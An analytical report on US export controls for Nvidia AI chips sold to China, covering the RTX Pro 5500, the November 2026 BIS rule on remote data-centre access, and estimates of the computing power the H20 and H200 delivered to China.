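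If the card's TPP is near 4,800, its legal status depends on whether Nvidia designed or marketed it for data centres. Nvidia calls it a "Workstation Edition" and gave it four display outputs. But it is built for rack-mounted workstations, and an operator can split it into two independent parts with 42 GB each, which is useful for serving several customers. The largest known buyers are internet companies, which presumably want it for AI services. A buyer's plans do not by themselves change the classification, but BIS could treat sales aimed at such companies as evidence of how Nvidia markets the card.

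A slowed RTX Pro 5500 would do between 148 and 297 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The standard training run would need 10,800 to 21,700 cards running at 40% of their peak, a rate that would be hard to reach over PCIe. Processing the 2,000-token prompt would take at least 0.9 to 1.9 seconds with 16-bit arithmetic. Even at 297 trillion operations per second, the card would be no faster than the RTX 6000D at decode for one user.

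Nvidia may not need to modify every card it sends to China. It rates the RTX Pro 5000, the next card down, at 2,064 "AI TOPS" and 1,344 GB per second of memory bandwidth. If the TOPS figure is for sparse computation, as it is for the RTX Pro 6000, the card's TPP is about 4,100. As a workstation card, it would meet the 2023 rule and all three bandwidth limits reported in April 2025.

### Orders for six million cards

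In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s for over $35 billion. Tom's Hardware wrote that the companies had spent the money, but Nvidia had told them it could not fill the orders. Two weeks later, Bloomberg put the total at $70 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order*. At the reported price of $11,000 each, that would buy about 6.4 million cards.

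The estimates of how many Nvidia can deliver look contradictory, but they cover different orders and periods:

| Report | Chinese orders | What Nvidia can supply | Approximate number of cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, October | Over 3 million | 10% of the orders | 300,000 |
| Bloomberg, early November | About 6.4 million | 1% of the orders over the next few months | 64,000 |
| Reuters, cited by TechRadar in November | Over 6 million | At most 3 million cards in 2027 | Up to 3 million |

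Bloomberg's sources spoke of "some tens of thousands" of cards in "the next few months". If that means three months, Nvidia would deliver about 21,000 a month. Making 3 million in 2027 would take 250,000 a month, about twelve times as many. Both estimates can be right if production grows very quickly, but 3 million is a maximum, and the smaller estimate is the better guide to early 2027.

The card is in short supply partly because Nvidia also needs its processor, the GB202, for the RTX 5090. TechRadar described rumours that Nvidia was reserving all future GB202 chips for its professional cards. Jeff Fisher, a senior vice-president at Nvidia, said in October that the RTX 5090 had "definitely not been discontinued", but acknowledged that supply was tight. Later that month, the overclocker der8auer reported that a company making RTX 5090s could no longer order the processor and memory it needed.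 Nvidia has a clear incentive to favour the professional card, whose price in China is 5.7 times the RTX 5090's launch price of $1,999.

Memory is another possible constraint. Each card uses 28 GDDR7 chips of the larger 3 GB size, so 3 million cards would need 84 million.

The orders may also exaggerate demand. Companies that expect a supplier to ration a product often order more than they need, hoping to get a larger share. Nvidia's deliveries will show how many cards the companies pay for.

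### Why the RTX 6000D had so few buyers

The RTX Pro 5500 has the same memory capacity and bandwidth as the RTX 6000D, so its memory cannot explain its popularity. It costs $11,400, compared with about $7,000 for the older card, and therefore produces 39% fewer tokens per dollar when decode speed depends on memory. An H20 costs about $12,000 and is nearly three times as fast as the RTX Pro 5500 at this kind of decode. Chinese companies are therefore paying much more for decode than they would have a year earlier.

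A higher TPP could justify part of the price. If Nvidia used nearly all of the TPP allowed for workstation cards, the RTX Pro 5500 has twice the RTX 6000D's AI computing power and can process prompts twice as fast. Unlike the H20, it can also do 4-bit arithmetic, which suits newer models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But that model needs at least 800 GB of memory, and eight RTX Pro 5500s have only 672 GB, so an operator would have to split it across more than one standard server.

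The alternatives to the card have changed more than the card itself. In September 2025, buyers could still hope for H20s and the B30A, and grey-market dealers sold RTX 5090s from $3,500. A year later, the White House had refused the B30A, the H20 had not returned in quantity, and the Chinese government was blocking most H200 imports. TechRadar has reported RTX 5090 prices of up to $9,000. Two at that price would cost $18,000 and have 64 GB of memory in total, so a single RTX Pro 5500 is cheaper and easier to use for a large model.

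Chinese companies also faced growing demand for computing power while their government restricted foreign chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. That would help sales of a card that is poor value for any one task but available without a US licence. It is less clear how much of the growth in demand came from inference, because none of the reported orders include a breakdown of what the companies plan to run.

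The Chinese government's position is the most uncertain part of the explanation. In September 2025, the government told large companies to cancel their RTX 6000D orders. The size of the new orders suggests that companies expect it to let the RTX Pro 5500 in, perhaps because the chip threatens sales of Huawei's best chips less than the H200 does. But companies had also sought millions of H200s and AMD chips before the government stopped most H200 imports, so the new orders are good evidence of demand but much weaker evidence of what the government will allow.

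The lack of better chips seems to be the main reason for the change. Greater demand and a possible increase in TPP could explain why companies would pay somewhat more for a similar card, but probably not why they went from lukewarm interest to ordering over 6 million.

### The November rule on remote access

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can rent one in another country. BIS had long left such rentals largely unregulated. In January 2009 it issued an opinion that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export rules, and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS's May 2026 guidance (BIS, 2026) concerned chips supplied for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. A data-centre operator from another country could still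 buy chips for itself and rent them to such companies.

BIS restricted this with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. In a press release, BIS (2026) wrote that the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It added that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release.

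Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that certain chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 total TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement applies worldwide, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It covers chips in entry 3A090, other than HBM, along with computers and related items that contain them. The rule still does not treat renting computing power as an export in itself.

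Several provisions make the requirement harder to avoid:

- An operator must add together "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a single system. It cannot stay under the threshold just by dividing a cluster between two buildings.
- The requirement also applies if an operator changes how it uses chips it already has. A data centre that started with European customers would need a licence before providing more than the threshold to Chinese ones.
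- Building a US chip into a foreign-made server does not exempt it. Some other export rules disregard US parts when they make up only a small share of a foreign product's value.

Data centres that already provided more than the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". That would be a serious threat to an operator that needs new chips every year, but less so to one that already has all it wants. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier deployments contestable, so operators may dispute whether they had broken any rule before November. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show a user.

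BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how data centres are added together to be important issues. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures two days before the rule took effect, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### How much computing power the threshold allows

The number of chips below the threshold depends on their TPP. For the H200:

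12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 760 chips

| | B300 | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 60,000 | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Chips at the threshold | 200 | about 760 | about 5,070 |
| Time for a run of 10^25 operations at 40% of peak | 19 months | 13 months | 13 months |
| Total memory bandwidth (thousands of GB per second) | 1,600 | 3,600 | 20,300 |

This is too little computing power to train a leading model quickly, but about 760 H200s could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek's V3, about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, in four and a half months. The same run would take 200 B300s nearly seven months. The B300s are slower because their TPP reflects 4-bit arithmetic.

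The threshold is a weaker limit on inference. About 760 H200s make 95 standard servers, each of which can run DeepSeek's R1 on its own. A Chinese company that needed more could rent from several independent operators, because requests from different users do not have to run in the same place. Its total capacity could then be far above 12,000,000 TPP without any operator exceeding the threshold, unless BIS considered the sites linked.

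The conversion to H20s shows how large the threshold is, but the rule probably does not restrict H20s, because the new requirement applies to chips in entry 3A090 and the H20 is too weak to fall under that entry. An operator outside China with 10,000 H20s therefore does not appear to need a licence under this provision. The same is true of the RTX 6000D, and of the RTX Pro 5500 if Nvidia kept it below the thresholds. As in 2023, BIS chose a measure that leaves out memory, so the chips it covers least are also the ones with the most memory bandwidth for their TPP.

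### Five more countries

The rule also requires licences for listed AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which BIS selected because buyers might divert chips elsewhere. It restores earlier requirements for three groups of countries that BIS considers security or weapons risks. It formally withdraws most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration never enforced.

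The licence requirement for the five countries does not apply to chips for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, though the exporter must report the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore supply its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence for that destination. It would still need a licence if it planned to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies from there.

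BIS already applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for Chinese companies' own data centres abroad. The November rule also made it harder for those companies to rent chips abroad, while the Chinese government was limiting imports.

None of the changes that Morrison Foerster lists affects the April 2025 bandwidth limits or the treatment of workstation cards. BIS set those limits in letters to individual companies, which it can leave in force without mentioning them in a published rule. The most closely related change applies to factories that make or package chips for designers BIS has not approved. They now have fewer ways to show that a chip is not a restricted data-centre product, but this should not affect Nvidia. The legal position of the RTX Pro 5500 therefore appears unchanged since its release.

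### Nvidia stops shipping the H200

On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H200) to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. She said Nvidia was "no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China" and that its forecast included no such sales. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

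At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would pay for 80,000 H200s. This fits Reuters' report that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 in recent months. With 10,000 H200s, a company can complete the standard training run in 29 days. The $2.4 billion was about 40 times Nvidia's revenue from the H20 licences of August 2025. If the 25% tariff applied to the full price, the US government collected about $600 million.

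Reuters also reported that around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for the Chinese government to approve their import to the mainland. This number does not fit easily with other records. At $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter. BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips by 11 May, of which at least 300,000 were AMD's, so Nvidia's share was at most about 580,000. The reported stock would exceed that, even without the chips that customers had already received. BIS approved more sales later, and Nvidia may not yet have recorded the stored chips as sold, but the estimate could also be too high.

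US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so moving H200s there requires the same kind of licence as sending them to Beijing. If the chips are in Hong Kong under valid licences, the remaining obstacle is on the Chinese side.

China's import restrictions are therefore the most likely reason for the halt, since Nvidia would have had little reason to send more chips to customers who could not import the ones already waiting. Nvidia may also have wanted to save scarce memory and factory capacity for newer products, but that would not explain why so many finished H200s were in storage. The halt was Nvidia's decision, and neither Kress's statement nor the November rule cancelled the licences.

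### Each chip's status in early December 2026

| | US licence for China | Chinese government's position | Latest reported sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Required since April 2025; BIS would probably presume denial | Discouraged purchases in 2025 | About $60 million under the August 2025 licences; Nvidia has stopped licensed Hopper shipments |
| RTX 6000D | Apparently not required | Told large companies to stop buying it in September 2025 | Weak demand; on sale in servers for China in April 2026 |
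| B30A (reported specifications) | Required; the White House refused to allow sales | No decision needed | None, apart from samples |
| H200 | Required; BIS reviews applications case by case | Blocks most imports | $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips in the quarter to 25 October, then a halt |
| RTX Pro 5500 | Reportedly not required | No reported ban, but no public approval | Orders for over 6 million; deliveries of tens of thousands expected over a few months |

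Kress's statement applies to both the H20 and the H200, because both are Hopper chips. Nvidia could resume shipments of either chip if it had a valid licence and its customers' government let them import it. A change of policy in Beijing could be enough for the H200, but Nvidia might also need a new licence from BIS to ship the H20.

Large buyers have little reason to choose the RTX 6000D now that Nvidia makes the RTX Pro 5500, which has the same memory and a less cut-down processor. If Nvidia keeps making the RTX 6000D, it could still be useful while the RTX Pro 5500 is scarce. But both cards use GB202 processors, so making more of one card may leave fewer processors for the other.

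President Trump was still ruling out Blackwell sales to China on 30 November, and Congress was considering a temporary ban on them. The RTX 6000D and the RTX Pro 5500 are also Blackwell products, but Trump's remarks were about Nvidia's leading AI chips. Whether the ban would apply to graphics cards depends on how the final law defines covered chips.

BIS could also stop the RTX Pro 5500 more directly by sending Nvidia a letter, as it did with the H20. Under the text of the January 2026 rule, Nvidia could then build up an export allowance through its US sales of the card, but to export 3 million cards it would have to ship 6 million in the United States.

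## How much computing power the permitted chips provide at the end of 2026

Between early 2024 and the end of 2026, Chinese companies received about 1.5 million H20s and roughly 100,000 H200s. Together these chips have the 16-bit computing power of about 325,000 H100s, which is probably less than a tenth of the computing power Chinese companies own or rent. The H20s provide more than two thirds of the combined total, even though each H200 is 6.7 times as fast as an H20.

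### H20s and H200s delivered to China

Nvidia does not publish how many of each chip it sells, so researchers divide its revenue by an estimated price. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), a guide to the research group Epoch AI's sales data, cites analysts who think Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024 for over $12 billion. Nvidia sold another $4.6 billion worth in the quarter that ended in April 2025, or about 400,000 chips at $11,400 each, the guide's central estimate of the 2025 price. Sales in most of January 2025, which neither figure covers, could add another 100,000.

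ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives almost the same total, 1,495,352 H20s. It relies on Epoch AI's data, so it is not an independent check, and the number is less precise than it looks. The main uncertainty is the price. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts China's H20 imports at almost $18 billion, which would buy 1.2 million chips at $15,000 each or 1.8 million at $10,000. An H20 has 0.15 times the H100's 16-bit speed, so the central estimate is:

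1,495,000 × 0.15 ≈ 224,000 H100-equivalents

The range of prices gives 180,000 to 270,000. Later sales hardly change this, because Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter after the licence requirement, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, and sales under its August 2025 licences brought in only about $60 million. Most of the $16 billion of H20s that Chinese companies ordered in early 2025 therefore never arrived.

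The $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales in the quarter to 25 October 2026 is equivalent to 80,000 H200s at $30,000 each, or 109,000 at $22,000, the bottom of You and colleagues' price range for 2025. There were also some sales in the previous quarter. According to *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Nvidia said that H200s for China made up less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue. That is at most $890 million, or 40,000 chips at the lower price.

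The two quarters together give 80,000 to 150,000 H200s, and 100,000 is a reasonable central estimate. Each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent. The total would be lower if some of the $2.4 billion was for H20s, which provide less than half as much computing power per dollar.

By May 2026, BIS had approved chips with the computing power of about a million H100s, but Chinese companies have received roughly a tenth of that. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would almost triple the delivered total if the Chinese government let them in.

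China has also become a much smaller part of Nvidia's business. You et al. estimate that H20s made up about 13% of Nvidia's sales of AI computing products while it could sell them freely. The $2.4 billion was 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue Nvidia reported for the same quarter.

The graphics cards add little so far. Nvidia has not disclosed sales of the RTX 6000D, but even 100,000 cards would amount to only 15,000 H100-equivalents. Deliveries of the RTX Pro 5500 have barely begun.

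### China's other sources of computing power

ChinaTalk estimated in spring 2026 that Chinese companies had access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. In a second article, ChinaTalk based its estimate on the computing power Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and got nearly the same figure. Both methods are very uncertain, so the close match may be partly luck.

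The largest addition since then is Huawei's output. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026: 750,000 of the Ascend 950PR, 320,000 of the 950DT and 430,000 of the older 910C. The two 950 models have about half the H100's computing power, and the 910C has about 80%:

(750,000 + 320,000) × 0.5 + 430,000 × 0.8 ≈ 880,000 H100-equivalents

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range | Estimate |
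|---|---|---|---|
| H20s, 2024 to 2025 | 224,000 | 180,000 to 270,000 | Calculated above |
| H200s, 2026 | 100,000 | 80,000 to 150,000 | Calculated above |
| A100s, A800s and H800s, bought legally by late 2023 | 217,000 | | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggled chips, through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Epoch AI |
| Huawei chips, through 2025 | 700,000 | | ChinaTalk |
| Huawei chips, 2026 | 880,000 | | Epoch AI |
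| Other Chinese companies' chips, to early 2026 | 203,000 | | ChinaTalk |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | ChinaTalk |

These add up to about 4.0 million, of which the H20s and H200s make up 8%. Their true share is probably lower, because the table leaves out smuggling in 2026 and most of that year's output from Huawei's Chinese competitors. If the competitors' output kept the same ratio to Huawei's as before, it would add about 255,000.

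On that assumption, licensed H200s made up about 8% of the AI computing power that Chinese companies bought legally for use in China in 2026. Bernstein analysts had forecast that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market would fall from 66% in 2024 to roughly 8% "in the coming years", according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Nvidia's share may already have fallen to that level.

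Other estimates of Huawei's output are lower. McGuire's central case for 2026 was a million chips, half of them 910Cs and half 950s, which comes to about 650,000 H100-equivalents. That is still more than six times the H200s delivered. But Huawei may struggle to sustain its output. By Epoch AI's count, only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made HBM, and Huawei's stockpile of foreign HBM should run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

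Smuggled chips probably provide two to three times as much computing power as the H20s. ChinaTalk's estimate for the smuggled chips is 452,000. Epoch AI's estimate is higher, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. Either estimate could be far off, since nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

The estimate for rented capacity is just as uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* calculates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent, more than enough for Chinese companies to rent a million. The November 2026 rule on remote access may reduce the amount they rent. The chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other, inside the same data centre. This makes the delay in communicating with distant data centres a weak reason for ChinaTalk's doubt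 that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large training runs.

Estimates of China's share of the world total also differ because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of global AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a later estimate, based on customs records, that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

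### The same chips measured by memory bandwidth

H100-equivalents understate the H20, whose main strength is its memory. By memory bandwidth, the H20s in China are worth far more:

1,495,000 × 4,000 ÷ 3,350 ≈ 1.8 million H100s

Huawei's total output for 2026 comes to about 1.15 million on this measure, because the 950PR, its most numerous chip, has a bandwidth of only 1,600 GB per second. Epoch AI thinks Huawei gave the 950PR slower memory because HBM was scarce, and so aimed it at prefill. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that the 950PR outperforms the H20 by 2.8 times, but the H20 should be 2.5 times as fast in decode for one user.

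The H20s also have more total memory bandwidth than the smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in about 466,000 chips. Even if every one had the 8,000 GB per second of a B300, their combined bandwidth would equal that of only 1.1 million H100s. For decode with few users per chip, the H20s therefore contributed more to China's capacity than all the smuggled chips together, although they provide only about a third as much computing power.

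Neither measure is enough for inference as a whole, which also depends on the speed of the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes an index, introduced in November 2026, that combines computing power with memory and communication between chips.

### Training runs on the delivered chips

The standard training run of 10^25 operations takes 90 days on 21,700 H20s or 3,250 H200s. The delivered H20s could complete about 69 such runs at once, and the delivered H200s about 31. If all these chips could work together, they could complete one run of about 10^27 operations in 90 days.

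The chips cannot all be used for a single training run, because competing companies own them and use many of them to serve customers. Each company's own supply is a better guide to how large a run is possible. Several large internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s, enough for a run of 3.1 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. That is almost nine times the size of the run that produced DeepSeek's V3 in late 2024.

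A training run the size of V3's would no longer be near the frontier. If DeepSeek's runs grew at the 4.2-fold annual rate that McGuire gives for the largest models, its run at the end of 2026 would take about 6 × 10^25 operations. Finishing it in 90 days would take about 20,000 H200s or 134,000 H20s. The 10,000 H200s could finish it in about six months.

Leading developers rarely publish the number of operations in their largest runs, but the size of their data centres limits how large those runs can be. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, so Colossus 2 has roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

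| | H100-equivalents | Largest run in 90 days at 40% of peak (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H200s | 10,000 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| All H20s and H200s delivered to China | about 325,000 | 10^27 |
| Colossus 2 | about 1.2 million | 3.6 × 10^27 |

One American data centre therefore has more than three times the computing power of all the H20s and H200s delivered to China combined. The table probably overstates Horinger's computing power, because Huawei's software makes it hard to reach 40% of peak in a large training run.

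### What Chinese developers have disclosed

Chinese companies have disclosed more about the chips they use to serve models than about the chips they use to train them. DeepSeek was unusually clear about V3, which it trained on 2,048 H800s. Ant Group has described in detail how it ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on H20s in 2026, but that does not show which chips DeepSeek used to train the model.

Chinese chips have made more progress in inference than in training. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that they already run popular models and are beginning to train some. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. The difference is understandable because a training run needs thousands of chips to work in step for weeks, while an operator running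 inference can send requests to another server if one fails.

According to McGuire, DeepSeek has also said repeatedly, including in its December 2025 paper on V3.2, that computing power is its biggest constraint. That fits the estimates above. China had many H20s by then, but they were much more useful for running models than for training them.

Some people go further and claim that Chinese developers trained models on Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from China. The evidence that such chips reached China is fairly good. Epoch AI estimates that Blackwells made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025, and cites a Financial Times investigation that found the B200 was the most widely available chip on the black market. But this evidence does not show who used the chips or for which models.

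Proof that a company had trained a model on Blackwells would not show that the chips were smuggled, because the company could have rented Blackwells abroad. US rules generally allowed this before November 2026. ChinaTalk's estimate of rented capacity includes large projects in Southeast Asia with leading-edge chips, such as a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia.

### The gap to Vera Rubin

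Nvidia announced on 17 November 2026 that it had shipped its Vera Rubin NVL72 system, which connects 72 new Rubin chips. Each chip has a memory bandwidth of 22,000 GB per second, according to Epoch AI, and can exchange 3,600 GB per second with other chips, counting both directions.

Nvidia advertises Rubin mainly on its 4-bit speed. For 16-bit arithmetic, the table uses the older B300's 2,500 trillion operations per second as a minimum for Rubin, so Rubin's advantage is probably larger than the table shows.

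| | 16-bit speed: Rubin's advantage | Memory bandwidth: Rubin's advantage | Links between chips: Rubin's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | at least 17 times | 5.5 times | 4 times |
| RTX 6000D | at least 17 times | 16 times | 28 times |
| RTX Pro 5500 (estimated computing power) | at least 8 to 17 times | 16 times | 28 times |
| H200 | at least 2.5 times | 4.6 times | 4 times |
| B30A (press reports, not permitted) | at least 2 times | 5.5 times | Unknown |

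For one user of the 70-billion-parameter model, Rubin's decode limit is about 314 tokens per second, compared with 69 for the H200.

In 2024, the best chip on the US market had 6.7 times the H20's 16-bit speed and 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. A fixed limit on computing power therefore becomes stricter every year. The H20's position relative to the best chips has worsened even more in memory, which Nvidia had not limited.

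The H200 is still useful despite the gap. The Institute for Progress found that companies had kept training leading models on earlier generations of chips for about four years, and it expected them to train on Hopper chips such as the H200 throughout 2026.

### Can quantity make up for weaker chips?

Nvidia sold the H20 without any limit on numbers, and it has so far brought China more than twice as much computing power as the much stronger H200. This supports the view that quantity matters more than the strength of each chip, but it doesn't show the effect of US policy alone, because the Chinese government kept most of the H200s out. If it had let in the 600,000 in Hong Kong, the H200s would have provided about three times as much computing power as the H20s.

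Weak chips still cost more for the same work, at least in training. The next table shows each chip's speed divided by its approximate price. For the B300, the price is Epoch AI's rough figure of $40,000, which is lower than Adamson and colleagues' $53,000.

| | Price | 16-bit operations per second per dollar (billions) | Memory bandwidth per $1,000 (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | $12,000 | 12 | 333 |
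| RTX 6000D | $7,000 | 21 | 200 |
| RTX Pro 5500 (estimated computing power) | $11,400 | 13 to 26 | 123 |
| H200 | $30,000 | 33 | 160 |
| B300 | $40,000 | 63 | 200 |

A Chinese company buying H20s pays about five times as much per unit of computing power as an American company buying B300s. The $18 billion spent on H20s would have bought 600,000 H200s, with 2.7 times the computing power. The H20 is the best value in the table for memory bandwidth, so a company that wanted it for decode lost nothing by being unable to buy the stronger chips. The H20's high price per unit of computing power therefore matters a lot for training but little for much of inference.

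Electricity is a smaller problem. At about 400 watts each, 1.5 million H20s draw 600 megawatts, while H200s with the same total computing power would draw about 160. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about $310 million a year before cooling, less than 2% of the price of the H20s. Power could still limit a single site, because a developer using H20s needs several times as much of it in one place.

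Networking is a more serious obstacle to large training runs. In an NVL72 system with B300s, 72 chips share a fast network and together have the computing power of 180 H100s. A standard server connects eight H20s, which together have the computing power of 1.2 H100s. Traffic that leaves the group has to use a slower network, and in Nvidia's 72-chip systems this cuts the speed per chip by a factor of nine. A run of 10^26 operations in 90 days would take 13,000 B300s in about 180 groups, or 217,000 H20s in about 27,000 groups.

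Huawei plans a system for late 2026 that connects up to 8,192 chips on one fast network, compared with 384 in its CloudMatrix. Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in such large systems. But distant chips in the system have to share connections, and Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well it works. Buyers of H20s or RTX Pro 5500s cannot get a ready-made system of this kind.

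Epoch AI's estimates support McGuire's view that China cannot make up for weak domestic chips by making more of them. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has about a seventh of the TPP, so the combined TPP of its chips is roughly 25 times smaller. The gap would be narrower at 16 bits. But Huawei's production problems do not limit the supply of Nvidia's chips for China.

The RTX Pro 5500 could be a better test than the H20. If Nvidia delivered the reported maximum of 3 million cards in 2027, they would provide 450,000 to 900,000 H100-equivalents, more than all the H20s and H200s so far. They would cost about $34 billion, enough to buy 1.1 million H200s. A company could use the cards to serve many customers, but it would struggle to combine them for a leading training run because they lack NVLink.
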